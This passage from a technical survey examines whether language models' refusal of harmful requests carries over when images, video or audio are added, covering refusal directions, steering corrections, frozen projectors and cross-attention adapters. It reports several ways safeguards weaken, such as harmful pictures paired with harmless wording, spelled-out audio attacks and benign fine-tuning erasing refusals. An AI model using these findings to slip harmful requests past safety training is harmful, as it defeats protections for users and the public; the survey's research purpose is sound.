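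Later work found that the offset can increase or decrease refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' blank-image experiments, ten of the 17 model settings with a clear shift became stricter and seven became looser. Refusal still changed when the image came after the request, even though the image couldn't alter the activations at the request's tokens, because each position draws only on earlier ones. When the researchers stopped later positions from attending to the image, all or part of the shift disappeared in most of the models they tested. In one model, adding the image's effect on the activations to a text-only request raised refusals, and removing it lowered them.

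Li and colleagues also found that adding an image can lower or raise refusal. A harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate for openly harmful typed requests from 90.7% to 76.9%, while any image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's rate from 85.6% to between 88% and 99%. Five of their ten models refused over 90% of such requests with or without an image. The 2024 LLaVA results are therefore a poor guide to how newer models handle harmful typed requests.

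### Harm that is only in the picture

Newer models still have trouble refusing when the typed words are harmless by themselves, as in a request for instructions to make "the object shown in the image" next to a picture of a bomb. The MMAligner study by Zhang and colleagues used requests of this sort and found that refusal fell by an average of 32 points, though the drop varied widely between models. Refusal fell by 26 points in GPT-5.4-mini and 22 points in Gemini-3-Flash.

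To find out why, the researchers computed a refusal direction from typed requests alone. For 20 harmless inputs, they pushed the activations at one layer along this direction until the model refused. They used the median push needed as the refusal boundary, and estimated it separately for inputs with images because those needed a different push.

| Model | Typed requests refused | Image requests refused | Typed requests past the boundary | Image requests past the boundary |
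|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.4% | 4.0% | 31.8% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 89.0% | 51.9% |

The share of requests past the boundary roughly tracks the share refused. To test whether the direction controls refusal when an image is present, the researchers pushed 50 harmless image requests per model by the median distance to the boundary. The models refused 68% to 92% after a push toward refusal, at most 8% after a push the opposite way, and at most 18% after a push at right angles. A push of that size should flip about half of the inputs by definition, so the important result is the difference between directions. The mechanism that produces refusals still works when an image is present, but many harmful images don't activate it.

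The size of the drop is less certain. In a later experiment in the same paper, LLaVA without any defense refused 25.4% of 772 image requests, apparently drawn from the same 972. That is 196 refusals, compared with six in the full set earlier, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed.

Results for video are similar. In *V-DEAL* (2026), a test of six models, harmful videos with harmless typed questions moved activations toward refusal, but usually less far than harmful typed questions did. The kind of answer the user wants can also weaken the signal. Gatys and Palaskar measured positions along a refusal axis when users asked for a point or box on an image. In the model VisionReasoner, harmful and harmless requests were almost indistinguishable, averaging 0.08 and 0.04. After safety training on such requests, the averages rose to 0.49 and 0.11.

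### Whether the models understand the request

A rival explanation is that the models fail to understand what the user wants. If so, the problem would be poor vision, and better image understanding would restore refusal without further safety training.

In the MMAligner study, other models judged the typed and pictured requests equivalent, but this does not show that the tested model understood them. The study therefore also used GPT-5.4-mini to grade the answers that were not refusals. On average, 61% fully addressed the harmful request, 31% partly addressed it and 7% were off topic. The off-topic share was 16% for LLaVA and 1% for Qwen2.5-VL, so misunderstanding may explain some of LLaVA's failures to refuse but few of Qwen2.5-VL's. The result for LLaVA-NeXT is weaker because only 25% of its answers fully addressed the request, and its three percentages are all exact multiples of 1/16,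 which suggests a very small sample.

Li and colleagues' results do less to rule out the rival explanation. With a neutral typed instruction, refusal ranged from 10% to 93% across models when the image was a harmful picture, and from 61% to 100% when it was a harmful sentence. Some of this difference probably reflects real ambiguity, because the purpose of a picture of a weapon is often less clear than that of a sentence. *V-DEAL* concludes that poor understanding does not fully explain the failures on video.

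The two explanations are harder to separate for sound. Kumar, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multimodal Safety via Conditional Decoding*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts text, images and audio. Its activations for harmful and harmless questions formed separate clusters. Yet when a synthetic voice spelled out the harmful word letter by letter, attacks on the 3-billion-parameter version succeeded 81.3% of the time. Telling the model to judge first whether the question was harmful lowered this only to 67.6%. But these rates count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the model didn't work out which word was spelled.

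Separate clusters are also weak evidence that the difference between them could affect a model's behavior. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) summarizes several studies in which directions that detected a property well had little or no effect when researchers used them to change behavior. Shifting the activations and checking how the answers change, as the MMAligner study did, is a better test.

### Reusing the text refusal direction

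Simply amplifying the text refusal direction often fails on images, though it might have let developers strengthen refusal without collecting any harmful images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) tested this on five recent models. At one layer of Gemma 3, amplifying the direction made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. Both safe and unsafe images lay far toward the refusal side in that model, although the unmodified model rarely refused either. The same position along the direction evidently doesn't mean the same thing for an image as for text.

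The researchers estimated this offset by averaging the activations for randomly colored images. Their method, MARS, subtracts the average μ before checking the score:

if r·(h − μ) > 0, replace h with h + ρr.

Here r has length 1, and ρ is the distance from h − μ to the nearer of two reference points, the average activations for accepted and refused text. Because ρ does not depend on how positive the score is, a harmless image that wrongly scores just above zero can still get a full-sized push.

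The image test asked models to describe safe and unsafe pictures, and the video test paired unsafe videos with harmless prompts.

| Model | Unsafe images refused, before → after | Safe images refused, after | Unsafe videos refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 1.3% | Not reported |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% |
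| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images. The method did little for InternVL on video, and it lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMMU, a test of college-level problems with images, from 50.8% to 38.2%. The image test counts every description of an unsafe picture as a failure, although describing a violent photograph can be legitimate. The low refusal rates before the correction therefore make the problem look worse than it is.

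Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, compared several corrections in five models, at three layers each. They used only harmful requests that the model refused as text, and included a random direction of equal size as a control. In a middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the average shift caused by a harmless image raised refusal from 15.9% to 61.9%, while the random direction left it at 15.9%. Subtracting the image shift worked clearly better than the random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer.

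No correction worked best everywhere. On average, refusal rose by 22 points with the image shift, 17 with a text refusal direction and 26 with a direction specific to jailbreak images. A typed instruction to ignore the image did about as well, raising refusal by 27 points, but such an instruction makes little sense when the user's question is about the image. The corrections are also specific to each model. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have activations of the same size, but their image shifts were nearly at right angles, and neither model's direction worked in the other.

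CMRM uses the difference between activations with and without an image, so the audit's image shift matches it more closely than the text refusal direction, which the audit labels "CMRM-like". The text refusal direction gave one of the best trade-offs in only two of 15 combinations, but this result should not count as evidence against CMRM in particular.

The measured benefit of these corrections depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. The audit mainly searched for refusal phrases at the start of the answer. When the researchers used a language model judge that also counted softer refusals and deflections, the refusal rate with images was already 81% to 95% before any correction. The image shift raised that rate by only 8 points on average, compared with 41 under phrase matching in the same experiment.

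Reported losses in general ability also differ. The audit found almost no loss on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, but the MMAligner study found that CMRM and three similar methods lowered average MMBench scores by 21% to 32% and reached average refusal rates of only 56% to 63%. MMAligner trains a low-rank adapter on 200 pairs of typed and image requests to move harmful image inputs past the boundary. It refused 99.8% of held-out requests from the same benchmark and lowered the MMBench score by about 1%. However, MMBench does not specifically test for over-refusal.

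### Moral judgments from pictures

Pictures can also change judgments that do not involve refusal. In dilemmas from a set of 84,240 cases that Yang and colleagues generated for six models, pictures made Llama-3.2-90B less sensitive to the number of lives saved. Each picture shows a scene in the style of a sandbox video game with the dilemma written on it, and the model answers yes or no. The researchers changed one feature at a time to estimate how much each affects the decision to act.

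When acting meant using someone's harm as a means to save others, the odds that Llama-3.2-90B would act were about 34% lower in text but 6% higher with pictures. For LLaVA-v1.6-34B, a personal benefit to the decision-maker lowered the odds of acting by about 16% in text but raised them by 58% with pictures. With captions, both effects fell between the text and picture results.

The same LLaVA model also rarely acted in text but almost always acted with pictures, regardless of the number of lives at stake. Its backbone had received little safety training, so a failure of that training to carry over can hardly explain the change. The effect is not inevitable, since Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed sensitive to the number of lives in every format, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the 8-billion-parameter version.

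Some of the changes are not clearly for the worse. In text, the models preferred to save the young over the old and the poor over the rich, and these preferences shrank toward zero with pictures. The paper calls this degradation, but many people would consider equal treatment an improvement. It also describes a "high refusal rate" in Gemini that collapsed with pictures, although Gemini refused only about 1% of the dilemmas even in text.

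The models could copy the written dilemmas almost perfectly, but copying a text is easier than reading it, weighing the numbers and answering in one word. The models might have the same values and still fail to apply them in a single step. A non-moral question about the same numbers, also answered in one word, would help to show whether the values differ or the models fail to apply them.

### Two causes in the same data

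Developers changed the backbone's weights during the extension in most of the models in these studies. The models' failures on images may therefore result from both unfamiliar activations and forgetting. Liu and colleagues treat LLaVA's answers to typed requests as those of its original backbone, Vicuna, but LLaVA's training had already changed Vicuna's weights.

Comparing typed and pictured requests within one extended model keeps the weights constant, but it can't fully show whether refusal failed to carry over to images or further training changed the model's behavior. Training on pictures paired with helpful answers can change the weights so that the model complies whenever an image is present. This habit would appear only on image inputs, so it would look exactly as if refusal had failed to carry over.

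Separating the causes requires extending the same backbone twice, once with its weights frozen and once with fine-tuning, and testing both versions on both kinds of request. Forgetting cannot explain a lower refusal rate on images in the frozen version. Any further drop in the fine-tuned version would come from the weight changes. Among the models here, the Llama 3.2 vision models may come closest to the frozen case, because they connect the image encoder to a Llama 3.1 backbone through added cross-attention layers. In the MMAligner test, the 11-billion-parameter version's refusal rate was still 27 points lower when the harm was in the image.

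## Training only a projector in front of a frozen model

The simplest way to extend a model without changing the backbone's weights is to train only a projector.

### From an image to vectors the backbone can process

Suppose a user attaches a picture of 392 by 448 pixels and types a question about it. A typical encoder E divides the picture into cells of 28 by 28 pixels and produces one list of numbers for each, which makes 14 × 16 = 224 lists. The projector P converts each list into a vector as long as a word embedding. The software then puts the 224 vectors into the same sequence as the embeddings of the typed words, and the frozen backbone f computes an answer from the whole sequence. Lee and colleagues write this in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* as

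p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)]),

where x is the image, q the typed question, a the answer and emb the backbone's own table of word embeddings. The semicolon joins the two parts into one sequence.

Training uses images paired with questions and good answers. For each example, the training software calculates how the 224 vectors should change to make the good answer more probable, then uses that result to calculate how the projector's weights should change. This calculation runs backward through the whole backbone but leaves the backbone's weights unchanged.

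### Why typed requests get the same answers as before

When there is no image, the sequence contains only the typed words, and the formula becomes

p(a | q) = f(a | emb(q)).

The projector isn't used when a request contains only text, so every possible answer has exactly the probability it had in the original backbone, however long the projector trained and whatever it trained on. The extended model therefore keeps the backbone's faults as well as its refusals on these requests. If the backbone refuses too many harmless ones, the extended model will too.

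The guarantee holds only if the rest of the input is the same, including the system prompt and the markers around each conversation turn. It also stops holding once a conversation contains an image, because the image's vectors are still in the sequence when the user types a harmful request several messages later. Hardware rounding can cause small differences in measured refusal even when the input is identical. In the blank-image experiments, repeated runs did not match exactly even though Zhang and colleagues always had the model pick the most likely token.

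The approach goes back to Frozen, a system that Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind described in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. They used about three million captioned images to train an image encoder and a linear projection in front of a frozen language model with 7 billion weights. The language model received each image as two vectors. The system correctly answered 29.5% of the questions in a visual test it had not trained for. When the researchers also trained the language model's weights, the score fell to 24.0%. They attributed the drop to having far less image data than the text originally used to train the language model.

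### A projector for a 743-billion-parameter model

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested the method on a much larger model. They connected an existing image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion weights, through a projector of about 50 million weights, or 0.007% of the total. They adapted the projector from the encoder's original companion model, trained it on 131,072 conversations about images, and then used reinforcement learning to train it on 16,384 mathematics problems shown as pictures. Both training stages changed only the projector.

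The researchers gave the model each test with and without the images, since a model can often guess the answer from the question alone.

| Test | Random guessing | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, difficult questions from many subjects | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% |
| BLINK, visual tasks with one image | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% |
| BLINK, visual tasks with several images | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |

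The images added 14.5 points on MMMU-Pro, a strong result for a method that had done poorly on such tests in smaller models. When a question came with several images, they added almost nothing. The scoring software could not extract an answer from 44.5% of the model's responses to these questions, compared with 1.7% when the same questions came without images. In those cases the software chose an answer at random, so much of the 39.6% score comes from guessing.

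The projector had trained only on single images, and the paper concludes that the ability to compare images does not emerge at any model size without training for it, though its own results are less clear-cut. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a second frozen model in the study, rose from 38.1% to 46.9% on the same tasks. Training the GLM-5.2 projector further on 1,000 examples of matching points between two pictures raised accuracy on that task from 26.2% to 56.4%, in a version of the test that combined the pictures into one. Much of the weakness therefore came from the projector's training, not from a limit of the frozen model.

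### How close image vectors come to text

The study measured how similar image and text vectors are inside the frozen model, but it did not test refusal. At the input, the average image vector and the average text vector are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. The similarity rises to 0.46 by layer 12 and to 0.91 by layer 77, the last. A refusal mechanism in an early layer would therefore receive image vectors very unlike text, while one in a late layer would receive vectors closer to text.

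The cosine of 0.91 is weaker evidence for carry-over than it looks. It compares averages, and the two groups of vectors remain largely separable even in the last layer. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.91 can also differ a great deal, because the part of one at right angles to the other has length √(1 − 0.91²) ≈ 0.41. If the refusal direction lies in that part, an image can resemble text in most respects and still fall short of the threshold for refusing.

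The projected vectors also don't resemble particular words. The cosine between an image vector and the nearest word embedding averaged 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors. The model still received usable information about objects. From layer 12 onward, the researchers could identify the part of a picture that showed a dog, using a method that estimates how each internal vector affects the model's later choice of words. Recognizing an object early is probably necessary for refusing a request about it, but it doesn't show that the model will refuse.

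*Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (Shukor and Cord, 2024) found a similar pattern in a frozen Vicuna model with 7 billion weights. Vectors from images, video and sound stayed separate from text vectors, although the two groups became more similar in deeper layers. The different types of input also relied on many of the same weights. The most important weights for one set of image questions overlapped about as much with those for sound captions (0.67, where 1 is complete overlap) as with those for another set of image questions (0.69). However, some overlap was certain because the measure of importance depends partly on the size of each weight, which is the same for every input.

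### The projector as a learned prompt

Lee and colleagues' other finding concerns behavior more directly. GLM-5.2 and the Qwen3 models in the study can write out their reasoning in a marked block before they answer. In the first stage of projector training, this block was empty in every sample answer. The trained projector then suppressed reasoning when the model received an image, even with the reasoning mode switched on. The published shares are for four Qwen3 models:

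| Frozen model | MMMU-Pro answers with reasoning, before reinforcement learning | MMMU-Pro score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19% | 26.5% → 31.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 35.6% → 41.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81% | 44.5% → 45.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 44.4% → 43.4% |

Reinforcement learning, which directly rewarded the models for filling the block, restored reasoning at all four sizes. Again, only the projector changed, so whether each frozen model reasoned depended on the vectors the projector supplied.

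The paper attributes the disrupted habit to the empty blocks. But it has no comparison run in which the sample answers included reasoning, so unfamiliar image vectors alone may have disrupted the habit. Under either explanation, freezing the weights did not preserve the model's behavior on the new input.

A projector can affect behavior in this way because part of its output need not depend on the image. Its last layer computes W₂h + b₂, where h is what the earlier part of the projector makes of one cell of the picture. If h̄ is the average of h over all images, then

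W₂h + b₂ = (W₂h̄ + b₂) + W₂(h − h̄).

The first term on the right is the same for every cell of every picture. It acts like the trained vectors in prompt tuning, which steer a frozen model by taking the place of written instructions in its input. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues described Frozen as a version of prompt tuning in which the prompt depends on the image. As a control, they trained the system with every image blacked out, so it could learn only a fixed prompt. It still scored 26.2% on the visual questions, close to the 29.5% it scored with real images.

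Learned input vectors can also change refusal. In *Sysformer*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) put a small network in front of five frozen language models and trained it to adapt the system prompt's vectors to each request. With Zephyr-7B, refusal rose from 33% to 93% on harmful requests and from 7% to 17% on harmless ones. With Llama-2 Chat, which had been over-cautious, refusal of harmless requests in a second test fell from 67% to 3%, but refusal of harmful ones also fell, from 99% to 81%. The harmless sets had only 30 requests each, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

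That network was trained specifically to change refusal, whereas a vision projector is normally trained on helpful answers to questions about images. If those answers include no refusals, the projector would lower its training loss by producing output that acts like a fixed prompt to "answer at once". This could make the backbone more compliant whenever an image is present. No study has yet shown that ordinary projector training has this effect, but freezing the backbone's weights doesn't rule it out.

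For the same reason, training safety into the projector may help, but the benefit is limited. *SPA-VL* (2024) reports that including the projector, as well as the language model, in a vision-language model's safety training consistently improved results on harmful images but barely changed those on text. However, Lee and colleagues caution that behavior conveyed through a projector works like an instruction in the prompt, so a stronger instruction, which a user might be able to type, can override it.

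### Direct measurements of refusal

Few studies have measured refusal in models with a projector and a frozen backbone. Shukor and Cord built three variants of LLaVA-1.5 with the language model frozen. These would have been ideal to compare with the ordinary fine-tuned version, but they studied task performance and hallucination rather than refusal.

In the most useful test, Li, Guo and colleagues (*Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, 2024) gave 750 harmful typed requests to two models and used a classifier to count the harmful answers. MiniGPT-4 has a frozen Llama-2 Chat backbone, and MiniGPT-v2 has the same backbone with a trained low-rank adapter.

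| Input | MiniGPT-4, frozen backbone | MiniGPT-v2, low-rank adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request to the original backbone | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Typed request to the extended model | 2.80% | 8.67% |
| Typed request with a blank image | 8.80% | 34.00% |
| Typed request with a related harmful image | 23.47% | 43.87% |

In the second row, the frozen model gave 21 harmful answers where its backbone gave one. The frozen weights cannot have caused this difference, although it seems to contradict the proof of exact retention. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but a different system prompt or decoding method could produce one this large.

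The rise from 2.80% to 23.47% is the clearest evidence that refusal can fail on images without any forgetting. The typed text contained the full request in every case, so the model did not need the picture to recognize the harm. Unfamiliar vectors and a learned habit of answering could each explain the rise, and the test can't separate their effects. MiniGPT-v2 did worse on every input, which suggests that changing the backbone adds to the problem. But the two systems may differ in other ways, so the adapter may not explain the whole difference.

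Results for sound are more encouraging. Held, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*, built DiVA by training an audio module, larger than a simple projector, in front of a frozen Llama 3. They note that in earlier systems, freezing the language model had not been enough to preserve its abilities on speech. To address this, they ran the model on each recording's transcript, took its final activation just before the first word of the answer, and trained the audio module to make the recording produce the same activation. They also trained the module to produce vectors close to the transcript's word embeddings.

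When this activation is the same for speech as for text, the probabilities for the first word of the answer are also the same. This should help preserve refusals, which depend heavily on their opening words. In *VoiceBench*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) gave several voice assistants 520 harmful requests, both as text and in a synthetic voice, and counted refusal phrases in the answers.

| Assistant | Typed requests refused | Spoken requests refused |
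|---|---|---|
| DiVA | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.5% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.7% | 96.7% |

LLaMA-Omni uses the same speech encoder as DiVA and a slightly newer Llama model, which its developers tuned further. It kept its refusals for typed requests but lost most of them for spoken ones. Training on the backbone's own responses probably explains much of DiVA's advantage, although the two systems also differ in their data. Other training methods can also preserve refusals for spoken requests. Qwen2-Audio did equally well on typed and spoken requests after supervised and preference training on more than 370,000 hours of audio.

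DiVA's refusals survived even though other abilities did not. It scored 25.8% on spoken multiple-choice questions from many subjects, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but 63.3% when the questions were typed. It still gave reasonable answers to ordinary spoken questions, averaging 3.7 out of 5, so it was not refusing everything. The benchmark does not test for over-refusal, which may account for part of the 98.3%.

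## Inserting cross-attention layers into a frozen model

Cross-attention insertion adds layers in which each text position looks up image features. The image vectors stay out of the sequence of typed words, where a projector would put them. The standard design comes from *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022), which added such layers to language models of up to 70 billion weights.

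### The gated layer

In a language model's self-attention, each position forms a query, compares it with its own key and those of earlier positions, and takes a weighted average of the corresponding values. In cross-attention, the queries still come from the text, but the keys and values come from the image, which Flamingo first compresses into 64 vectors.

Let h be the list of numbers at one text position. The backbone passes this list from layer to layer, and each layer adds its result to it, so researchers call it the *residual stream*. With X for the image features, a new layer changes h in two steps:

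h′ = h + tanh(a) · A(h, X)

h″ = h′ + tanh(b) · M(h′)

Here A is the cross-attention and M is a small feed-forward network. Each new layer has its own gates a and b, which are trained numbers. Tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and tanh(0) = 0. Both gates start at 0, so at first the new layers add nothing and the model gives exactly the backbone's answers, even when there is an image.

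The simplified backbone from earlier refuses when a request's score along the refusal direction is at least 3, and a harmful typed request scores 5. Suppose that after some training a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, so tanh(a) is about 0.46 and tanh(b) is about 0.20. Suppose also that A contributes −4 and M contributes −3 along the refusal direction.

| Situation | Cross-attention adds | Feed-forward step adds | Final score |
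|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with an image | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After training, with an image | −1.85 | −0.59 | 2.56 |
| After training, no image, whole layer skipped | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After training, no image, only the cross-attention skipped | 0 | −0.59 | 4.41 |

In the second row, the image makes the model answer a request it would otherwise have refused, even though the backbone's weights are unchanged. The last row shows a less obvious danger, which is that the feed-forward step runs even without an image because it needs only h′ as input. A loss of 0.59 leaves the score above 3, but the same loss in each of ten layers would bring it below zero. The software has to skip both the cross-attention and feed-forward steps when there is no image to leave typed requests unchanged.

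### What the gate protects and what skipping protects

The gate preserves the backbone's behavior only at the start of training. In the smallest Flamingo model, the gates moved away from 0 quickly in every layer. Starting them at 0 mainly makes training smoother. Without the gates, training became unstable, and the model's overall score on image and video tasks fell from 70.7 to 66.5.

The original LLaMA-Adapter, an earlier text-only method, shows that a gate and frozen weights are not enough to preserve a model's behavior on typed requests. According to *LLaMA-Adapter V2* (2023), it froze the language model LLaMA and added trained vectors to the attention in the upper layers, behind a gate that started at zero. These vectors were active for every typed request because they were meant to teach LLaMA to follow instructions. The gate preserved the old behavior early in training, but the behavior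 then changed as intended.

Skipping the new layers when there is no image protects typed requests after training. In Flamingo, each text position can look up only the most recent image before it, and a position with no earlier image looks up nothing. The code for Llama 3.2's vision models in vLLM, a program for running language models, multiplies the outputs of both steps by a mask that is 0 for any text position with no image to look up, so both additions are exactly zero there, whatever values the gates have reached. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* also describes a text-only version of the model that does not load the image encoder.

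As with a projector, the protection ends once a conversation contains an image. In Flamingo, every text position after an image cross-attends to that image or a newer one.

Alayrac and colleagues also tested the effect of freezing. When they fine-tuned the language model along with the new layers, the smallest Flamingo's score fell from 70.7 to 62.7, which they attributed to catastrophic forgetting. The score covers only image and video tasks, so it shows that freezing helped with those but doesn't measure text ability. Flamingo also can't show whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests, because its backbone, Chinchilla, was a pretrained model without the later training that teaches assistants to refuse.

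### How Meta built Llama 3's vision models

Meta applied the design to models that had learned to refuse. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes vision versions of language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Meta inserted a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model, which added about 100 billion weights to the largest version.

| Stage | Language model in place, always frozen | What Meta trained |
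|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on about 6 billion image-text pairs | Pretrained Llama 3 | New layers and image encoder |
| Further pretraining on about 500 million images, at higher resolution | Pretrained Llama 3 | New layers and image encoder |
| Supervised fine-tuning on conversations about images | Instruction-tuned Llama 3 | New layers and image encoder |
| Direct preference optimization | Instruction-tuned Llama 3 | The vision adapter |

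Between the second and third stages, Meta replaced the pretrained language model with the instruction-tuned one and kept the new layers. The swap can work only if instruction tuning leaves the model's internal activations similar enough for the new layers to remain useful. Most of the new layers' training therefore took place with a model that had not been trained to refuse.

The new layers could adapt to the refusing model during the last two stages, but the paper does not mention refusals when it describes the image training data. It lists conversations by human annotators, converted academic datasets and synthetic questions. Many of the preference pairs teach accuracy by contrasting a correct answer with one that has a deliberate mistake, such as a wrong object or number. The safety measures in this part of the paper apply to the pretraining images, from which Meta removed sexual and violent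 material. This filtering makes the model less likely to produce such content, but it may also mean that the new layers were trained on few of the images that should trigger a refusal.

Meta used the same approach to add video. It inserted more cross-attention layers and trained only the video components, keeping the language model and the image components frozen. The model's answers about still images therefore cannot change if the software skips the video layers when processing those images.

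### The released Llama 3.2 models

The paper described its vision models as unfinished. In September 2024, Meta released two vision models under the name Llama 3.2, with 11 and 90 billion weights. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, describes a separately trained adapter made of cross-attention layers on top of the text model Llama 3.1. It does not specify whether the text weights stayed frozen. *Llama Herd Expands*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they did and that Llama 3.2 therefore answers text-only requests identically to Llama 3.1.

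The published scores are consistent with this. The larger model scores 68.0% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and *NVLM* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists the same score for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One matching score is weak evidence, but Meta has published the weights of both models, so anyone can settle the question by removing the new layers and comparing the remaining weights.

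According to the card, Meta trained the released models for helpfulness and safety with supervised training and RLHF, using the same safety measures as Llama 3 and paying particular attention to how the model handles harmless prompts. If the text weights were frozen, any safety training on images could change only the new layers and the image encoder. The advantage is that this training could not damage refusals of typed requests. The new layers can learn to push activations toward refusal when a picture is harmful, but they can also learn to push them away from refusal if nearly all their training examples are helpful answers.

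The card's figures for computing time show how short this training was.

| Training | 11-billion model, GPU hours | 90-billion model, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two pretraining stages | 245,000 | 1,770,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 896 | 3,072 |
| RLHF | 224 | 2,048 |

If Meta followed the paper's recipe, the new layers spent more than 99.5% of their training time attached to a language model without instruction tuning, so it is unsafe to assume that the backbone's refusals shaped them. Short training can still change refusal a great deal, though. Ten safety examples were enough to restore it in the Llama model that Guo and colleagues had damaged.

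Meta's release post, *Connect 2024* (2024), describes testers' attempts to provoke harmful answers with images. It also introduces Llama Guard Vision, a separate model that checks text and image inputs and text outputs. Such a filter can make a product safer, but it does not affect whether the model it protects refuses harmful requests. Neither the post nor the model card gives a refusal rate.

The MMAligner study measured refusal and found it 27 points lower in the 11-billion-parameter model when the harm was in the image. If Llama 3.2 has Llama 3.1's text weights, both models should refuse typed requests at the same rate, which was 76.2% for Llama 3.2 in that test. Running Llama 3.1 8B on the same typed requests, with the same system prompt and formatting, would test this. A clear difference would mean that the text weights had changed or that the software was not skipping the new layers.

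The drop on images is close to the 32-point drop for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the same test. The two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of cross-attention, but keeping images out of the text sequence evidently did not prevent the drop. Yang and colleagues found that images also changed the moral judgments of the 90-billion-parameter version.

### What freezing costs in vision

In 2024, Dai and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia compared frozen and unfrozen backbones in a cross-attention model of their own, NVLM-X. They always froze the language model while pretraining the new layers. For the supervised stage, they either kept it frozen or trained it too. These are the results with a backbone of 72 billion weights:

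| Test | Backbone frozen | Backbone trained |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU, college-level problems with images | 54.4% | 57.4% |
| MathVista, mathematics with images | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| VQAv2, questions about photographs | 85.3% | 85.2% |
| TextVQA, text in photographs | 76.2% | 80.2% |
| ChartQA, charts | 76.2% | 82.9% |
| DocVQA, documents | 76.4% | 82.9% |
| OCRBench, reading text, out of 1,000 | 722 | 828 |

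Freezing the backbone made no difference for ordinary photographs and lowered scores on reasoning tests by three or four points. The largest losses were in reading charts, documents and other text in images. Dai and colleagues call the overall loss moderate. Their training data included the training sets of TextVQA, ChartQA and DocVQA, which may exaggerate the gap because a trainable backbone could adapt more fully to the style of those questions. This cannot fully explain the gap, because the data also included VQAv2's training set, and unfreezing brought no gain on VQAv2.

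The researchers mixed in text-only examples to protect text ability while training the backbone. The average over four text benchmarks rose from 79.8% for the original backbone, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, to 82.3%. The whole rise came from mathematics. The MATH score rose by 10.9 points, while general knowledge and programming each fell by slightly less than one point. None of the four benchmarks tests refusal.

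Freezing the backbone leaves text scores unchanged by design. Dai and colleagues, for example, list no drop in text performance for Llama 3's vision models, although Meta had not released those models for testing. If the backbone is trained, its text ability has to be measured, and the results apply only to the abilities tested.

Training the backbone removes the guarantee that the model will handle typed requests as it did before. NVLM-X's backbone was trained, so switching off the new layers leaves an altered language model, which may refuse more or less often than Qwen2 did. The text data mostly taught general conversation, mathematics and programming. One of the datasets was a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, and Guo and colleagues had destroyed a Llama model's refusals by training it on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. Nvidia's much larger mixture may have a different effect,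 but good mathematics scores don't show whether the model's refusals survived.

The same applies to a developer who downloads a frozen-backbone model and fine-tunes all of its weights on company documents. If the developer trains only the new layers or the image encoder, the model's responses to text-only requests do not change.

### Whether the cost is still the same

The loss in reading text may come more from Nvidia's training setup than from freezing the language model. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter vision model also kept its language model frozen, and it scored 92.2% on DocVQA and 83.4% on TextVQA, both higher than NVLM-X with a trained backbone. Meta had kept training the image encoder and found that this improved text recognition, whereas Nvidia froze its encoder throughout. Meta also inserted new layers twice as densely and used billions of image-text pairs. We can't tell from this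 comparison which of these differences mattered, but it does show that a model with a frozen backbone can read documents well.

Newer work has weakened a second claim in *NVLM*, that a frozen backbone performs poorly with a projector because the projector has too little capacity. Lee and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 reached 71.4% on MMMU with a trained projector alone, well above either version of NVLM-X. GLM-5.2 is a much larger and newer language model, and MMMU rewards knowledge and reasoning, so the result is little evidence about reading small print. Still, for a developer choosing a method today, the 2024 figures are a poor reason to give up keeping the model's behavior on text exactly unchanged.

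### Writing sound into the backbone's memory

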